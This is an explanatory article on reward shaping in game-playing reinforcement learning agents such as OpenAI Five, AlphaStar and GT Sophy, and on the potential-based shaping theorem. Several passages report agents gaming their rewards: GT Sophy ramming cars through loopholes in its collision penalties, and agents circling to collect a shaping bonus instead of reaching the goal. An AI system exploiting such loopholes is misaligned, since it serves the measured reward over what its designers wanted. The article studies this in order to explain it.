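# Reward shaping and intrinsic rewards in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

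## Reward, winning and the problem of rare feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Games suit this method because their rules are fixed, a computer can play them millions of times, and they end with a winner. Researchers have used them as test cases for decades, from backgammon and chess to Go and team video games such as Dota 2.

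The obvious reward for a game is its result, but many designers add other rewards. Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for events during the game that good players value, such as gathering resources. Intrinsic rewards come from the agent's own experience, for instance from how unfamiliar a situation is. Designers use both because a result arrives only once per game and carries very little information about how to play. With either method, the agent can learn to collect the added rewards instead of learning to win.

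### A small game and its vocabulary

We can define the terms with a toy game. The player starts on square 3 of a corridor with five squares, numbered 1 to 5. There is a key on square 1 and a locked door on square 5. Each turn, the player moves one square left or right, and moving into a wall wastes the turn. The player picks up the key by stepping on square 1, then wins by reaching square 5 with the key and opening the door. The player loses after twelve moves without a win.

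The state is everything about the present that matters for the future, which here means the player's square, whether the player holds the key, and how many moves remain. The actions are left and right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. A short table is enough for this corridor. In larger games the policy is usually a neural network, and if players see only part of the board or map, the network has to use their past observations as well as the current one. The reward is a number that follows each action, here 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. Two-player games more often use +1 for a win and -1 for a loss.

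What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the game, with later rewards counting for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form. If r(t) is the reward at step t, the return from that step is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. The fastest win in the corridor takes two moves left and four right, so the reward comes on the sixth move. With γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

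A value function gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows a particular policy. Under the best play, the state one move from the door with the key has a value of 1. Two moves away the value is 0.9, three moves away it is 0.81, and so on back to 0.59 at the start. Actions also have values. Going left from the start has a value of 0.59, while going right first wastes two moves and has a value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent that knew these action values could choose correctly by comparing them, without planning a route to the door. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go left until the agent has the key and then go right.

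Discounting is partly a convenience, but it also changes which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent in a longer game can choose between a certain win on move 20 and a gamble that wins on move 6 half the time. A player who cares only about winning takes the certain win. With γ = 0.9, the certain win is worth about 0.14 and the gamble about 0.30, so the optimal policy gambles. Maximising this return is equivalent to maximising the chance of winning only when γ = 1.

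The agent knows none of the values at first and has to estimate them from play. In a common scheme, the agent plays, records what it did, and compares the return that followed each action with its current estimate of the state's value. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. This works only if the agent receives some reward during play.

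### Never winning, and not knowing why

Exploration is the problem of finding a reward in the first place. An untrained agent moves more or less at random. If the corridor's clock allowed only the minimum six moves, an agent that chose each move by coin toss would win one game in 64. If the corridor were ten times as long and the clock allowed only the minimum 60 moves, the chance would fall to one in 2⁶⁰, roughly one in a billion billion. The agent would then almost certainly score zero in every game it played, so all actions would look equally good and it would learn nothing. The difficulty persists in a milder form even after some success, because an agent that repeats what has worked will not find out what works better.

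Credit assignment is a different problem, which begins once the agent has won. Suppose a random player goes right, left, left, left, picks up the key, then goes right, left, and right four times, and opens the door on the tenth move. Four of those moves cancelled out, but the reward of 1 does not show which four. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described how to share the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They also point out that credit depends on what comes later, since picking up a key is worth nothing if the policy never goes on to open the door. The policy keeps changing during training, so the right amount of credit for the same action changes too.

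Finding a reward and identifying which moves led to it are separate problems that need different solutions. Starting every game with the agent next to the door and the key in hand would guarantee early wins, but in a longer game the agent would still have to work out which moves were useful. Even a perfect method of assigning credit would not help an agent that has never received a reward.

Dota 2 shows how severe this problem can be. Two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the enemy's, in a game that lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the game's world champions in 2019. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. The paper gives 150 moves for a typical game of Go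 and 80 for chess. The agent also has more actions to choose from at each step, on average between 8,000 and 80,000 depending on the character, compared with about 250 in Go.

A win or a loss gives at most one bit of information about all the decisions in a game. Suppose a certain opening move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Detecting the effect of this one move at two standard errors would take about 20,000 games with it and another 20,000 without it, even with everything else held constant. Learning algorithms do better than this by sharing experience between similar situations, but they still penalize good moves in lost games and reinforce poor moves in won games.

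Discounting makes the problem worse. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, which can be very small when k is 20,000. Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time per step (0.133 seconds in their case). The horizon is roughly how far ahead rewards still carry weight. The table below shows what a win is worth at several settings.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon in Dota 2 | Weight of a win 150 steps away | Weight of a win 20,000 steps away |
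|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13 seconds | 0.22 | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| 0.9993 | about 3 minutes | 0.90 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.99984 | about 14 minutes | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.99996 | about 1 hour | 0.99 | 0.45 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9993, which OpenAI used for much of its experimental work, the final result would keep 90% of its weight at the first move of a Go game, but less than a millionth at the first move of a Dota game. With a 14-minute horizon, the longest in OpenAI Five's main training run, a win at the end of a 45-minute game would keep about 4% of its weight at the first move.

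Setting γ very close to 1 restores the weight of distant rewards, but the return then includes the consequences of thousands of later decisions by both teams, which makes the effect of any one action harder to identify. Berner and colleagues took an already skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and resumed its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose, with diminishing gains, up to the longest horizons they tried in that experiment, six to twelve minutes. So an agent can learn from rewards thousands of steps away, at least if it already plays well. They did not expect long-range planning from an untrained agent, which most needs earlier rewards to learn from.

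### Four kinds of reward

One of the main options in the corridor example is an outcome reward, which gives the agent 1 for opening the door and nothing for anything else. This reward is hard to misinterpret, but the agent learns slowly from it.

A designer who knows what the key is for might add a reward of 0.1 the first time the player picks it up in each game. This extra reward is a shaping term, and the outcome reward plus all its shaping terms is the shaped reward. A player that chooses moves by coin toss has a one in four chance of reaching the key in its first two moves, but only a one in 64 chance of winning in six, so feedback comes much sooner and much closer to the moves that earned it. In this example, the best policy stays the same, and its return rises from about 0.59 to 0.68. However, a badly chosen shaping term can make a different policy the best one. One family of terms,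 potential-based shaping, has been proven to leave the best policies unchanged.

A designer can add an intrinsic reward without knowing anything about keys. The agent might receive 0.1/√n on its n-th visit to a state, counting over all its games, so the reward shrinks with each visit. Holding the key for the first time opens up many new states, and the bonus encourages the agent to explore them. It would encourage the agent just as strongly to explore an empty side passage. Curiosity bonuses of this kind are the best-known intrinsic rewards, though others are based on what the agent has learned or on its influence on its surroundings.

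A learned reward is designed by an outer training process. Suppose a hundred agents are in a hundred corridors, each with its own internal rewards for touching the key, entering a new square and letting time pass. Each agent learns to maximise its own rewards. The outer process scores the agents only by how many doors they open, discards the reward schemes of the worst agents, and copies those of the best with small random changes. Evolution is roughly similar. Animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most foods, let alone their own reproductive success, but they have inherited tastes that usually lead them to eat well. The kinds of reward can also overlap, as when an outer process sets the weight on a novelty bonus.

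### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" predates its use in computing. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, traces it to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms* described the method of successive approximation, in which a trainer first rewards rough versions of a behaviour and then only closer ones. He first did this by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where he and two students taught a pigeon to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley with its beak. The experience led him to coin the term. His *How to Teach Animals* later encouraged ordinary readers to try such training at home.

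A pigeon will not bowl by accident, so a trainer who gave grain only for a complete performance would wait forever. This is the exploration problem again, and by the mid-1980s researchers had applied Skinner's remedy to a program that learned to balance a pole. Skinner's trainer keeps raising the standard, so a pigeon once rewarded for glancing at the ball must later do more to get grain. In reinforcement learning, however, "reward shaping" has come to mean adding extra rewards to the original one. The designer often leaves them in place throughout training, so a program may still be rewarded for the equivalent of that glance in its last game.

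### Self-play, ratings and top human-level play

Most of the strongest game-playing agents learn largely through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This eases part of the exploration problem, though it doesn't make credit assignment easier. When two equal beginners play a game that must have a winner, one of them wins, so every game produces an outcome reward. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the agent. However, the agent may learn to beat only its current self and forget how to answer older strategies. To reduce this risk, OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and past versions in the other 20%.

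An agent that plays itself wins about half its games however good it gets, so researchers need another measure of progress, such as a rating system. In Elo, which is used in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts the result, and both ratings change when the result differs from the prediction. A player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. TrueSkill, a later system that also handles teams, records how uncertain each rating is. Berner and colleagues set their TrueSkill scale so that random play scores 0. On that scale, a player about 8.3 points ahead should win 80% of games, which is equivalent to a lead of about 240 Elo points. Their hand-written program, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs, had a rating of about 105, and the version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. These ratings measure play against a pool of other programs on one version of the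 game, so measuring an agent's strength against people requires games against people.

A claim that an agent plays at the level of top humans therefore rests on matches it won against leading players, under stated conditions that may restrict the game. OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 champions, two games to none. The match used 17 of the game's 117 playable characters and excluded several items that let one player control many units at once. The agent bought equipment according to hand-written rules, not its learned policy. It also received the state of the game as data, whereas a human has to look around a screen.

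An equally strong team would win both games one time in four, so the two wins are weak evidence that the agent was better than OG. OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, it still won about 99%. Most of those opponents were far weaker than OG, so the public games are better evidence that the agent had no easily found weakness than that it was better than the best professionals. Neither test covered the other 100 characters.

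## How a hand-designed reward carries human expertise

Designers of a shaped reward use their knowledge of the game to decide which events matter, how much each one is worth, and when it counts. Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function for OpenAI Five at the start of the project, based on the team's familiarity with Dota 2. They made only minor changes afterwards, when new versions of the game came out, so the agent spent ten months learning from its designers' beliefs about good play.

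### Which events matter, and how much

Each player in Dota 2 controls one character, called a hero. Heroes earn gold and experience, largely by killing creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base along three paths called lanes. Gold buys equipment, and experience makes the hero stronger. Towers and other buildings protect each base.

OpenAI Five's reward function covers a win and 20 other results. These are the main ones:

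| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | -1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | -0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | -0.16 | The hero that landed it |
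| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Spending one second in the wrong lane | -0.15 | The hero in the wrong lane |

The weights work as exchange rates. One death cancels the reward for 167 gold, and so do about seven seconds in the wrong lane.

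Two of the entries, for killing enemy heroes and creeps, have negative weights even though good players try to make these kills, because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards. The designers thought the total was too high, so they subtracted from it. For a creep, the correction brings the total down to about 0.4. The agent's gain from an event is therefore the sum of the event's own weight and the rewards for everything that happens along with it.

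The notes to the paper's list of weights contain more of this expertise. A hero keeps its reward for gold after spending or losing the gold. A reward based on the hero's current balance would have penalized every purchase. For buildings, the team receives two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the last third when it falls. A team that reduces a tower to half health and then retreats still earns a third of the reward, so the agent gets feedback on failed attacks.

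Health has a curve of its own. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the agent receives twice the change in this score. Dropping from full health to three-quarters costs 0.25, while dropping from one quarter to zero costs 0.93. Experienced players know that a small wound matters much more to a hero who is nearly dead, and the curve puts a number on that. The team chose the curve once and never tuned it.

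### When a reward counts, and for whom

Heroes become so much stronger during a game that the last part produces far more gold and kills than the first. Without a correction, the agent would learn mostly about late play. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. This factor cuts the rewards by 40% every ten minutes.

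Suppose a hero earns 600 gold. At minute 0 the reward is 600 × 0.006 = 3.6, or 72% of the reward of 5 for a win. At minute 30 the reward is multiplied by 0.6³ = 0.216, so the same gold gives 0.78, or 16% of the reward for a win.

Discounting makes the difference larger. With a 14-minute horizon, a win at minute 45 adds only about 0.2 to the return at minute 0, so the immediate reward for 600 gold is 18 times as large. Early in the game, the agent therefore learns almost entirely from its designers' opinion of what a good opening looks like. The win outweighs the gold only later in the game. At minute 30 it adds about 1.7, more than twice the reward for 600 gold at that point.

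Because one team's gain is the other's loss, the designers also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. When one hero earns 3.6 and nobody else earns anything, each enemy loses 0.72. A team can therefore gain as much by preventing the enemy from earning gold as by earning the same amount itself.

A setting called team spirit, written τ (tau), controls how far teammates share their rewards. If ρ is the reward a hero earned and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

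r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

With τ = 0, the hero in the example keeps all 3.6. With τ = 0.5, it receives 2.16 and each teammate receives 0.36. With τ = 1, all five heroes receive 0.72 each. The total is always 3.6. Every hero receives 5 for a win regardless of τ, so at minute 0 a win is worth 1.4 times as much to the hero as the 600 gold when τ = 0, and seven times as much when τ = 1.

The designers wanted heroes to act for the team, which means sharing rewards fully (τ = 1). But full sharing makes credit assignment harder, because a hero receives rewards for things its teammates did. In tests of early training, agents with no sharing learned fastest at first, and τ = 0.5 worked best once agents were moderately skilled. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later on, but the tests ended too early to confirm this. Changing τ as the agent improves is closer to Skinner's rising standard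 than most reward shaping is.

### Whose judgement goes into the reward

The OpenAI team relied on its members' own knowledge, but designers can also base their judgements on records of human play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, builds an economy and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings.

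AlphaStar's main reward is the result of the game, with a value of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, and no discounting. Its designers assigned no value to resources or kills, but they added shaping terms, called pseudo-rewards, for following a strategy from a human game. The training system picks a human game at random and extracts the build order, which is the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and a list of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game.

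The agent earns more reward the more closely its game matches these records. Edit distance compares the build orders by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human built A, B, C and the agent built A, C, the distance is 1. Hamming distance compares the second record by counting the entries that differ. Each pseudo-reward applies with a probability of 25%, so the agent also practises without it.

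The pseudo-rewards address an exploration problem. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so it will stop building them long before it learns to use them well. A reward for copying a human who built aircraft keeps the agent practising. The rewarded events change from game to game because they depend on the human game being copied. The designers chose only which features to compare.

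The relevant human expertise for Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent, was the judgement of referees. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes training the agent to race in a realistic driving game. In July 2021, four copies of the agent lost a team event to four of the world's best drivers by 86 points to 70. They won the rematch that October by 104 to 52.

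The agent's main reward is the distance it covers along the centre line of the track, and it gets no reward for finishing first. It receives penalties for leaving the track and hitting walls, and on two of the three tracks, for letting its tyres slip. With only the distance reward, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it safely instead of trying to overtake. The designers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Because they are equal, an agent can't increase its total reward by letting a car pass and then overtaking it again.

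Sportsmanship was much harder to express as a number. Racing referees, called stewards, decide who was at fault in a collision, and their rules leave room for interpretation. The game records only that two cars touched. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the designers' first attempt, which penalised any contact. The agent sometimes braked for no good reason when other cars were near. When the designers trained an agent with very large penalties to see the effect more clearly, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

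The team next tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. The team had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version left loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before the July event, the agents were ramming test drivers out of the way.

The final version gave the agent a small penalty for any contact and larger penalties for specific offences. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, the agent also received a penalty for collisions it had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the specific penalties could be severe without making the agent timid.

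OpenAI kept its first choice of what to reward for the whole project, while Sony had to revise its collision penalties repeatedly. One likely reason is that OpenAI could judge its reward by counting the agent's wins, but Sony's reward also had to match stewards' opinions, which the game did not measure.

### Other channels for human knowledge

Shaping is one of several ways to put human knowledge into an agent. A shaping term changes what the agent learns to maximise. Demonstrations give it examples to copy. Scripts make some of its decisions. The choice of observations determines what information it has, and a curriculum determines which situations it practises. Most strong agents combine several of these, so a good result does not show that the reward caused it.

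Demonstrations did most of the work in AlphaStar. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This was enough to place it above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged its policy from moving far from this imitation of human play. Vinyals and colleagues tested the contribution of each ingredient with an ablation, measured in Elo points:

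| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy records and pseudo-rewards | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent has a rating of 418, so the agent without human data was very weak. Most of the improvement came before the designers added any pseudo-rewards. The last step, which includes the shaping, added 140 points, a lead that predicts winning about 69% of games. This overstates the effect of the shaping alone, because the last step also gave the policy the human strategy as an input. The experiment used one map, one match-up and a limited amount of training, and adding the ingredients in a different order might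 have changed how much each appeared to contribute.

OpenAI Five did not learn from demonstrations, and its designers used human games only to vary which items the heroes bought during training. However, they wrote fixed scripts that decided what to buy, which abilities to improve, which items to keep ready for use and how to control the courier that delivers them. The reward for gold therefore taught the agent to earn money that it spent according to human-written rules.

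The designers also changed the situations in which the agent practised. A powerful creature called Roshan guards the Aegis, which carried a reward of 5 for every hero. Early in training the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, so they learned to avoid it and would have kept doing so after they became strong enough. The reward could not correct this because heroes that never fought Roshan never received it. The team randomized Roshan's health between zero and its full value, so that the fight was easy in some games and the agent had a chance to discover the reward.

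GT Sophy needed similar help. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* confirms that it trained from its own experience and not from human demonstrations, but a retired competitive driver helped the designers choose the situations it practised. One was the slingshot pass, in which a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. Because the chance may come only a few times in a race, or never, the designers set up this situation repeatedly. Simple programs drove the other cars along chosen lines so that the agent would not learn to pass on only one side.

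People also chose the final policy. Policies kept varying in small ways after training had levelled off, so a committee studied their results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. This added human judgement without changing the reward.

The channels also affect one another, so the effect of a reward weight depends on what else the agent has learned. When Sony AI trained agents from scratch against different opponents, those that faced only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that faced aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and raced poorly. The designers had also found early on that penalizing any contact made the agent too cautious. A similar penalty caused no such trouble in the final agent, which they attribute to better driving skills and better training opponents.

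### Faster learning or a fixed style of play

Shaping may only save time, by leading the agent sooner to the play it would eventually have learned from the results. OpenAI's test with rewards only for winning and losing gives this view some support, since that agent also learned to play, though much more slowly. Alternatively, shaping may also set the agent's style of play, because the agent keeps maximising the extra terms for as long as they remain in the reward.

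A fighting game provides a good test. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for one-on-one duels in Blade & Soul, an online game by the South Korean company NCSOFT. Each player tries to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes. The basic reward was 10 for a win and -10 for a loss, plus any change in the agent's lead in health, with each player's health on a scale from 0 to 10. The designers then used three sets of weights to produce three styles:

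| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step (0.1 seconds) | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health against opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a fight | 66.6 seconds | 91.7 seconds | 179.9 seconds |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

Before discounting, the aggressive agent loses 14.4 points in time penalties over a full three-minute fight, more than it receives for winning. Its fights were short, while the defensive agent's nearly always ran to the time limit. The three agents trained at the same time and drew opponents from a shared pool, so the reward weights are the obvious explanation for the difference.

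Faster learning can't explain it, because the agents were about equally strong. Each played 1,000 fights against a baseline agent that had only the basic reward, and they won between 59.5% and 63.8%. These wins don't show that the style rewards made them better than the baseline, because the baseline had also trained differently, against only its own earlier versions. In a separate test against unfamiliar opponents, agents trained with a shared pool of opponents won 73.6% of fights on average, compared with 64.4% for agents with separate pools. So at least part of their advantage over the baseline probably came from the variety of opponents in training.

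The aggressive agent won slightly less often than the other two against the baseline but did best against professionals, winning 11 of 12 fights. In an interview after some of the fights, Oh and colleagues learned that human players often need breaks between exchanges, which this agent did not allow. The exact win rates are unreliable because the professionals played only 34 fights in total, and two of them chose how many to play against each agent. Even so, the results suggest that a designer's choice of style can affect how well an agent does against humans without making much difference against other programs.

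The collision penalties in GT Sophy had a similar effect. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of them, the agent became more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged it much too unsportsmanlike. More training would be unlikely to restore sportsmanlike driving, because the rest of the reward gives the agent little incentive for it. In this case the designers wanted fair driving for its own sake, so the penalties were part of the goal.

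But the reward left other parts of the driving to the agent. The agent earned reward for distance covered, whatever line it took through a corner, and it found lines that surprised the experts. Igor Fraga, a former world champion of the game, said that one of them "was not a possibility before because we never realized it". Designers leave the agent free to find its own method when they reward a result, such as progress round the track, but they fix part of the method in advance when they reward a way of playing, such as staying close to an opponent.

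GT Sophy also had a weakness that its reward may help explain. On a straight, it took the first chance to overtake, even when the opponent had room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when a good human driver might have waited. The agent made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which gives a horizon of about ten seconds. The reward for gaining ground arrived immediately, while much of the benefit of waiting would have come beyond that horizon. Wurman and colleagues describe the weakness as a lack of strategy and did not test whether the reward contributed to it.

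The designers of the Dota 2 agent used one reward term specifically to change its style of play. At one stage, all five heroes moved down a single lane together and fought anyone they met, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The team began assigning heroes to lanes at random and added a penalty for being in the wrong one. A later ablation showed little benefit from this, so the expert correction may have been unnecessary. The paper reports no such test for most of the other individual reward weights.

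Berner and colleagues modelled their shaping loosely on potential-based shaping, but without its guarantee that the best policies stay the same. An accident during development suggests that the missing guarantee mattered. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's roughly 159 million parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which the designers believe is why training had never produced the improvement. If they are right, more training on the same reward would not necessarily have helped.

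## Extra rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

When a shaped reward and the chance of winning favour different policies, more training can make an agent better at earning the shaped reward rather than at winning. Potential-based shaping prevents this conflict because its extra rewards cancel out over a whole game, so they can guide the agent early on without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, although the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

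### A bonus that makes circling pay

Suppose a game has two squares, A and B, and a goal. From A, the agent can only go to B. From B, it can go back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the game. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going directly from A to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

A designer who wants faster learning adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. The direct route now pays 1 for the first step and 4 for the second, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. But an agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever collects the bonus on every second step:

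1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy is now to avoid the goal, and a simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment rode in circles for the same reason.

The bonus rewards each step toward the goal but doesn't penalize steps away from it. A penalty of 1 for each step back would nearly solve the problem, but it comes one step later than the bonus, so discounting reduces its weight to 0.9 and the agent still gains 0.1 from each circle. To remove this gain, the reward for moving forward must also be multiplied by 0.9.

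Potential-based shaping does this by giving every state a number, its potential Φ, which scores how promising the state is. Each move then adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward, where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses. Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B adds 0.9. Moving from B to A adds -1, and so does moving from B to the goal. A full circle from A therefore adds 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The direct route earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, exactly as it did without shaping.

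| Route from A | No shaping | Bonus of 1 per step towards the goal | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| One circle, then the goal | 2.19 | 4.73 | 2.19 |
| Circling forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

The step that wins the game is penalised because the agent received 0.9 for reaching B, and the deduction on leaving B cancels that reward whichever way the agent goes. Going on to the goal still gives the agent 2 in total, while going back loses it 1. The shaping moves part of the reward for winning to an earlier step without adding to the total.

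GT Sophy's matching reward and penalty for gaining and losing ground worked in a similar way, but without the discount factor.

### The theorem and its proof

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper, titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, state the theorem for Markov decision processes, models in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. If the extra reward has the form F, a policy is optimal with the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal with the original reward. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong.

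The proof follows one game from its first state, s₀, and adds up the shaping rewards with their discounts. The first three moves add:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N moves, only two terms are left:

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of zero, the first of these terms is zero. In a game that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it does not control its starting state. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the policies keep their order. The sum cancels for every possible sequence of moves, so the result also holds on average in games that involve luck.

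This kind of shaping doesn't change how policies rank against each other, so a policy that was almost optimal before shaping is still almost optimal afterwards. This holds even if the agent can't see the full state, because the cancellation of the extra rewards depends only on which states the game passes through.

Klassen presents a second proof that uses values instead of whole games. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential. In the example, Φ(B) is 1, so the value of B under the best play falls from 3 to 2. The values of all actions available in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

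An ideal potential Φ would equal the true value of each state under the best play. Every correct move would then earn a total reward of zero on average, and every mistake would bring an immediate penalty. In the corridor game with the key and the door, the correct first move would earn 0 and the wrong one about -0.11, so the agent could learn which way to go first without ever having opened the door.

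A designer who knew these values would already have solved the game, so in practice the potential is an estimate. One experiment in the 1999 paper used a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step. The estimated value of a square was therefore minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. In another experiment, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

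However, potential-based shaping can't teach a style of play that the original reward doesn't favour. If GT Sophy's collision penalties had been potential-based, they would have cancelled out by the end of the race and left its best policy unchanged.

### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that for any shaping term that is not potential-based, there is some game in which adding it makes a worse policy the best one. A designer who doesn't know how a game works and what it rewards therefore can't guarantee that such a term will leave the best policy unchanged, though it may still do no harm in a particular game.

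In the circling example, where the goal pays 3, a bonus of 1 per step makes circling the best policy. If the goal paid 4, the same bonus would leave the direct route best, since it would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, compared with 5.26 for circling. With the original goal, a bonus of 0.8 would also be safe, but if γ were 0.99, any bonus above about 0.06 would make circling better. A designer therefore has to know the rewards, the layout and the discount factor to find the largest safe bonus.

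Only a potential-based shaping term can add the same discounted total to every route from a given state to the end of a game. To see why, suppose a term F does this, and let −Φ(state) be the total from each state. The total from the current state must equal the shaping reward F for the next move plus γ times the total from the next state. Rearranging gives F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), which is the potential-based form.

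Any other term must therefore add more on one route than on another. If the difference is 0.3, someone can build a game in which the agent must choose between these two routes and the second is truly better by 0.1. The shaping term makes the first route look better by 0.2, so the agent learns to take it.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only safe kind of added reward even when the designer has certain types of information about how states follow one another. More changes may be safe for a particular, fully specified task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

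The flat bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key in the corridor is not potential-based, and it is safe only because the game's rules require the key for every win. A potential-based version would set Φ to 0.1 while the player holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key would then add 0.09, each further move with the key would subtract 0.01, and the last move of the game would subtract 0.1. Along the fastest route, the discounted total of these rewards and penalties is zero, so the return stays at 0.59 instead of rising to 0.68. The agent still gets a reward when it reaches the key.

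### A head start for the agent's estimates

Extra rewards that add up to nothing can still help an agent learn. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that they have the same effect as giving the agent better initial guesses about the value of each action.

The result is simplest for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state.

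Wiewiora compared two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with, say, zeros in its table. The second receives no shaping rewards, but each of its entries for a state starts at that state's potential. If both go through the same experiences, each experience changes both tables by the same amount.

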